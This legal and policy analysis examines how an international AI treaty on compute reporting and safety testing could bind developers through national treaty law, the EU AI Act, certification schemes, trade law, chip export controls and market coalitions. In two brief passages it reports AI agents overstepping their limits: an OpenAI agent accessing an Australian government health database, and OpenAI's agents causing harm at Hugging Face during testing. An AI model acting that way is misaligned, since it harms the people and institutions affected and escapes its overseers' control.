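France and the Netherlands have monist systems. Under Article 55 of the French constitution, a ratified and published treaty prevails over statutes if the other parties apply it too. Parliament must authorise ratification of a treaty that changes matters governed by legislation. Articles 93 and 94 of the Dutch constitution make published treaty clauses binding if their content can bind everyone, and require judges to disregard conflicting statutes.

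Under French and Dutch rules on treaties, a clause that named developers and set a precise threshold could bind them without a national statute. Such a clause would probably come through the EU instead, because the AI Act already covers most of the subject and the EU may have the exclusive power to conclude such a treaty, as the Commission argued for the Council of Europe's AI convention. If so, the French and Dutch rules would matter mainly for subjects outside EU law, such as military models.

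### Canada and India

Canada's federal government can ratify a treaty without a vote in Parliament, but it cannot always carry the treaty out. In the *Labour Conventions* case of 1937, the Privy Council, then Canada's highest court of appeal, struck down federal laws on working hours, weekly rest and minimum wages. Parliament had passed them to implement international conventions, but working conditions were a provincial responsibility. Ratifying the conventions did not expand Parliament's power, unlike the treaty in *Missouri v. Holland*, which had expanded Congress's power.

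Canada's federal parliament could probably regulate the largest AI models. It can make criminal law, and in 2021 the Supreme Court of Canada let it set minimum carbon prices because provinces could not deal with the problem separately. A province might still argue that AI contracts and local businesses fall under its jurisdiction. The last federal AI bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so Parliament would need a new bill.

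India is also dualist, and Article 253 of its constitution lets Parliament implement any treaty, even on subjects that normally belong to the states. The Supreme Court has occasionally given effect to a treaty before Parliament legislated. In *Vishaka* (1997), it used the UN convention on discrimination against women to write rules on sexual harassment that employers had to follow until Parliament passed a law 16 years later.

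An Indian court might do something similar for a safety-testing duty, but *Vishaka* rested on constitutional rights to equality and dignity, and there is no obvious constitutional right to know how much compute a company used. In March 2024 the government told platforms to get permission before offering under-tested models, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later after start-ups protested. India's AI guidelines, published in November 2025, rely mostly on existing laws and voluntary measures.

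### The United Arab Emirates

The hypothetical developer's data centre could be in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where OpenAI and several partners announced a campus of up to five gigawatts in 2025. The UAE ratifies treaties by decree, and its constitution requires the seven emirates to help carry them out. The Federal National Council, an advisory body, can't block a treaty. The government could therefore quickly adopt the federal law or decree that an AI treaty would need.

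That law would have to deal with the financial free zones in Abu Dhabi and Dubai, where federal criminal law applies but federal civil and commercial laws do not. If the reporting duty were purely commercial, a cloud company registered in a free zone could argue that it was exempt. The federal law could avoid this by making non-reporting a criminal offence, or the zones could pass matching rules.

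The UAE might also have to report to the United States about the same chips. Most advanced AI chips come from American companies, and the United States can attach conditions to export licences. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad. A data centre that already checks its customers for American export officials could give a treaty authority much of the same information.

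### Jurisdictions and routes compared

| Jurisdiction | EU regulation or directive | Treaty clause that courts apply | Law that could carry the duties | How a changed threshold reaches developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Possible, unless the Senate declares otherwise | None federal; state laws in part | Through Congress or an agency it authorises |
| China | No | Unlikely for regulatory duties | 2023 generative AI rules, if extended | State Council regulation |
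| Britain | No | No | None | Automatically, if the Act refers to the treaty "as amended" |
| South Korea | No | Possible | AI Basic Act | Presidential decree |
| Japan | No | Possible | 2025 AI law, without penalties | Cabinet order, if a new law allows it |
| France, Netherlands | Yes | Possible, probably through the EU | AI Act | Commission's delegated act |
| Canada | No | No | None | Regulation, if a new law allows it |
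| India | No | Rarely | None specific | Rules, if a new law allows them |
| UAE | No | Possible for precise clauses | None specific | Federal decree or cabinet decision |

The "No" entries in the second column concern national law, not sales in the EU.

### One training run under three legal systems

Suppose a treaty enters into force on 1 January 2030 and requires each Party to make developers report any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP at least 30 days before it starts. A developer plans an 87-day run in the UAE from 1 March to 26 May and plans to release the model in September.

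The UAE ratifies in time and in November 2029 issues a decree that makes data centres responsible for the report, which is due on 30 January. The decree bars the data centre from starting the job until the customer supplies the number of parameters and training tokens. The developer supplies them because it has no other site with 100,000 free chips. If the data centre files a false report, the UAE authority can fine it or cut off its power.

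In Britain, ministers sign the treaty but wait for legislation before ratifying. Parliament passes the Act in July 2030, two months after the training run ended, so the developer hasn't breached any duty under it. However, the Act bars the sale of any model above the threshold until the regulator has received its compute figure, no matter when the model was trained. So the developer reports to the British regulator before the September launch. The regulator can then compare the reported figure with the one from the UAE and stop British sales if they don't match.

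The American president also signs the agreement, but the Senate does not vote on it and Congress passes no reporting law. So the United States isn't a Party, and after *Medellín* the president's signature gives courts nothing to enforce. If state law has not changed, the developer still publishes its risk assessments under Californian and New York law when it releases the model. No American authority can require the company to report the compute figure, although its engineers calculated it in California and two foreign governments have it.

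## Developers based outside the participating states

An American company may have to report to a foreign state even if it has no such duty at home. A state can regulate a foreign company that has a real connection with it, such as a data centre in its territory or customers in its market. An agreement can therefore affect developers whose home states refuse to join, if the participating states control something those developers need.

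### Connections that let a state regulate

International law separates the power to make a rule from the power to enforce it. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turks. When the *Lotus* docked in Istanbul, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1927 that Turkey could apply its own law, because the deaths had occurred on a Turkish ship. It also said that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. If the *Lotus* had sailed straight to France, Turkey could have charged the officer but could not have arrested him there without French permission.

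The United States can regulate the hypothetical developer because it is an American corporation. But American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country, so Congress would have to say clearly that a reporting duty covers training in the Gulf state. The statute should also mention foreign subsidiaries, since a subsidiary set up in the Gulf would not itself be an American company.

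A developer's home government can sometimes stop a model in every country. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the most capable American models "went dark worldwide" for 18 days in June because of the US government. No foreign regulator has comparable control over an American developer.

The Gulf state can regulate the training run because the chips are on its territory. Few other states could regulate developers on this basis. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the EU's at about 5 per cent. Without the United States and China, an agreement would cover at most a tenth of that capacity. The developer's current data centre would be covered, but its next one could be in Texas, outside the participating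 states.

The EU, Britain and Japan can claim jurisdiction over foreign AI developers that sell in their markets. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), the Court of Justice let the European Commission apply competition law to foreign producers that had made a pricing agreement outside Europe, because they carried it out by selling in Europe.

A state can also act when a foreign company causes harm on its territory. Australia could have acted on this basis after an OpenAI agent accessed a government health database there. But this basis arises only after harm has occurred, so it supports prosecutions and claims for damages better than it supports a duty to test.

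| Connection | State in the example | What it could demand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | United States | Reports and tests for every model, wherever trained | No federal law requires them |
| Computing | Gulf state | A report before the run, and chip-hour records | The developer can train elsewhere next time |
| Sales | EU, Britain, Japan | A compute figure and test results before launch | Only models on sale there |
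| Harm | Wherever an accident happens | Compensation or criminal penalties | Too late for a warning |

### Selling into the EU

The AI Act applies to foreign developers mainly when they supply models to the EU market. Article 2, reproduced in the legal database ETO AGORA, covers providers that place general-purpose models on that market, wherever they are based. Giving a model away doesn't exempt a provider, because the definition in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* includes commercial supply "whether in return for payment or free of charge".

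Article 2 also covers some foreign companies that place nothing on the EU market, if people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. A recruitment firm in Singapore that uses AI to rank applicants for a bank in Paris could fall under this clause. But the clause covers AI systems, while the duties to report compute and test for systemic risk apply to models on the EU market.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU by written mandate before launch (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*). According to The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.54*, the representative checks that the developer has written the technical documentation and met its other duties, and keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years. The AI Office can write to the representative as well as, or instead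 of, the developer (Steptoe, *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models*, 2024). A representative that has reason to think the developer is breaking the Act must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why.

A developer in California can't avoid the Commission by ignoring its letters, because the Commission can contact the developer's representative in the EU and get documents from it. But fines for breaching the EU AI Act's rules on models fall on the developer, and a representative with a small office in Dublin has few assets to seize.

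The European Commission's main leverage over a foreign developer is its power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the company. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can block European customers within hours. But if it has published the model's parameters for download, nobody can retrieve the copies already on private computers.

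Italy showed in 2023 that a single market can change an American developer's behaviour. Its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country, then restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. Those changes took little work, however, and a developer might resist a demand for months of extra testing.

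### Certifying whole countries

Restricting market access can also put pressure on a developer's home government. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. It would check whether a state had adopted the agreed standards and could enforce them. Participating states would refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and would stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those states.

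Trager and colleagues outline a standard with three kinds of licence. A developer would need one for itself and another for each model above a threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. Data centres with more than, for example, 1,000 advanced chips would also need a licence, and could not sell computing power to unlicensed developers. National regulators would deal with the companies, so most trade secrets would stay within the country. If a state lacked enough experts, the international body could monitor companies there directly.

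If the United States had no certificate, the hypothetical developer could not sell its model in participating states, however well it had tested the model. If the Gulf state kept the unlicensed developer as a customer and let it use 100,000 chips, the state could lose its own certificate and with it the right to import more chips.

A state might also have to write the trade bans into its own law to be certified. Governments often hesitate to punish a state that breaks an agreement, because each would prefer that others bear the burden. Under such a law, the punishment would be automatic, and a government would need to make a political effort to avoid it. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a major market could lead other states to leave in turn.

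The scheme resembles aviation oversight, in which ICAO audits governments and each country decides whether to admit airlines from states that fall short. China, for example, recognises foreign pilots' licences only if the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. The proposal also borrows from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The task force put the United Arab Emirates on its "grey list" in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024, after the country tightened its supervision. A Gulf state that lost an AI certificate might likewise tighten its supervision.

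Large states are harder to discipline. In 2016 the Financial Action Task Force rated the United States non-compliant on the transparency of company ownership, but never put it on its grey list of countries with weak controls on money laundering. An AI certifier might be just as reluctant to fail the country where most of the leading developers are based.

AI is also harder to stop at a border than an aircraft. A customs officer can't see whether engineers used an uncertified model to write a car's braking software. Participating states would probably have to cover direct sales of models first and products made using those models later.

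### What trade law would allow

WTO rules limit how far a member may discriminate between trading partners, but they allow measures necessary to protect life or health. Trager and colleagues explain that a WTO panel would weigh the importance of the aim, the measure's contribution to it and the damage to trade, and would consider whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. They expect certification to pass this test if it reduces the risks from AI, partly because WTO rules on technical barriers favour measures based on international standards.

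A trade dispute over shrimp suggests that a ban on AI from non-participating states may also need to exempt developers that meet the agreement's duties. The United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the aim, but objected that the ban excluded even shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if they came from an uncertified country. The United States then admitted turtle-safe shipments from uncertified countries and became more flexible about how countries could qualify. The Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

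An AI import ban would probably need a similar exception for developers that had passed the agreed tests but whose home state had no certificate. An American developer could then meet the agreement's standards without waiting for the United States to join. But the exception would also reduce the pressure on the American government to join, since its companies could keep selling abroad.

The WTO's security exception is a less reliable defence. Trager and colleagues emphasise that it covers action a state "considers necessary" for its essential security, but panels have not let governments alone decide when it applies. In 2022 they rejected an American security defence of steel tariffs because they found no emergency in international relations. The United States blocked the rulings by appealing to the Appellate Body, which had lacked enough judges to hear appeals since December 2019. A state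 that lost a case over AI certification could do the same.

### Chips and cloud computing

An agreement could also require its members to withhold chips from outsiders. The 2025 MIRI draft would normally require this. The United States already restricts chip exports on its own. Since October 2022 it has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and its rules also cover many chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

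Export licences can include reporting duties. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department let G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they met security and reporting requirements. Neither Gulf state had to pass a law for those conditions to apply. Members of an AI agreement could likewise license chips only to data centres that report every large training run, wherever the customer is based.

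Conditions that depend on one government can change quickly. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks the newly elected Congress probably has bipartisan majorities for restoring and strengthening export controls on chips, and that doing so would help the United States in any treaty negotiation with China.

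Cloud companies can report customers that a state could not otherwise reach. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could assist cyberattacks. It had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office a year later. Under a treaty, cloud companies in participating states would have the same duty, so a developer from a non-member state would have to disclose its training run in order to rent the chips.

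If the United States stayed outside the agreement, the members would have to use their control over other parts of the supply chain as leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Forethought, a research organisation, discusses a "chips for frontier access" deal, in which such countries would keep supplying the United States in exchange for access to its best models. They could also ask for test results in return.

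This leverage would take effect slowly, because the 100,000 chips that the hypothetical developer already uses would keep working. The United States could also retaliate, since ASML's machines contain American components.

### A coalition of markets

In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argued in a Project Syndicate commentary that "middle powers", influential countries other than the United States and China, should combine their markets. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they want access to those markets to depend on mandatory testing before release and independent audits. They name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's member states as possible partners, and suggest preparing common demands for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a September call for control of frontier AI.

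A developer has more reason to accept testing and audits when a coalition requires them than when one country does. Suppose they cost the developer €100 million a year. If it sells €50 million of access in South Africa, it would rather leave that market than comply with a South African requirement. If all the partners impose the same requirement and together account for €6 billion of its sales, it will probably comply. Each partner outside the EU would still need its own law.

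BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* quotes a policy adviser at a meeting in Ottawa who said that if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacks the chips. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition.

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, objects that market-entry rules in these countries in effect target development in the United States and China. He wants safety advocates there to focus on national interests instead of global governance. Brookings, an American think tank, calls a collective effort crucial but says it should remain modest and preserve the countries' choice and bargaining power. Requiring test results before a model goes on sale might fit within those limits because it protects a country's own customers, but requiring an American developer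 to stop training would not.

Competition between the United States and China could help the coalition. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) suggests that their rivalry for markets may give countries such as India leverage. An American developer that left India would risk losing its customers there to a Chinese one. But the coalition would then have to apply the same tests to the Chinese model, because otherwise its rules would only change which company supplies the model.

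Britain could add another large market to such an agreement. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Britain's prime minister has promised that the country will lead on a global AI agreement, and that the government is considering a law on reporting serious AI incidents.

### Models kept private, withdrawals and unpaid fines

A company can avoid a condition on sales by keeping its model off the market. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Springlex's *Article 54 Authorised representatives of providers of general-purpose AI models* excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 of the Act also exempts a company's own model if it is used only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If the hypothetical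 developer kept its new model in California to help design the next one, the EU would probably receive neither a compute figure nor a test result.

A model that is never sold could still cause harm, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face during testing. Only a rule based on where the developer is incorporated or where the computing takes place would reliably require a report on such a model. Under Trager and colleagues' scheme, the developer would need a licence before training it in any certified state, even with no intention of selling it.

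A developer can also leave a market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer EU users a forthcoming model that could process images as well as text, and blamed unpredictable regulation. When a company withholds a model from Europe, Europeans cannot use it, but criminals elsewhere can still use it to attack them. ECFR's *Capability club* argues that middle powers need guaranteed access to frontier models, partly to defend against cyberattacks. A government that depends on a model for its defence will hesitate to ban it.

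Fines work only where a company has assets to seize, because American courts don't normally enforce foreign fines. France fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company with no office in the EU, €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The company called the Dutch fine unenforceable, and the Dutch authority began to examine whether it could hold the directors personally liable.

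The hypothetical developer is more exposed than Clearview because it has European customers. If it sells €2 billion of access a year in the EU, national courts could order those customers to pay their bills to the Commission until the payments covered the fine. The maximum fine of €600 million equals less than four months of those sales. If the developer had already left the EU market, the Commission would have no customer bills to collect.

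### American retaliation and the EU's reply

A developer's home government can also retaliate against countries that regulate the developer. In 2026, the EU announced that it would fine Google €890 million under its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large online platforms. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The fine did not concern AI, but most developers that the Commission can now fine under the AI Act are American.

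Retaliation can cost far more than a fine brings in. The EU exported about €530 billion worth of goods to the United States in 2024. If exports stayed at that level, an extra tariff of one percentage point would cost about €5.3 billion a year, six times the Google fine. Carmakers and drug companies would bear much of that cost, which would give them reason to lobby against strict enforcement of AI rules.

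The threat of US trade retaliation has worked elsewhere. In June 2025, Canada dropped its tax on large digital companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR) writes that the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

The Commission has answered earlier pressure by insisting on the EU's right to regulate its own market. In December 2025 the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, and four campaigners from entering the country over what it called censorship of Americans. The Commission condemned the decision and said it would respond if necessary to defend its regulatory autonomy. The EU also has a law against economic coercion, in force since December 2023, which allows countermeasures such as tariffs and limits on foreign services. A qualified majority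 of member states must support its use, and those that export most to the United States may be reluctant to do so.

The European Commission sent AI developers its first information requests in August, despite Trump's threat over Google. But answering questions is a small burden for a company. Ordering a company to withdraw an American model would be a much harder test of the EU's willingness to enforce its rules despite US opposition.

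A coalition of markets could make retaliation more expensive for the United States, but only if its members agreed in advance to respond together. They could borrow a rule from export-control groups, whose members promise not to approve a sale that another member has refused. If one partner blocked an untested model, the others would block it too. Without such a promise, the United States could offer each partner a separate trade deal in return for dropping the tests.
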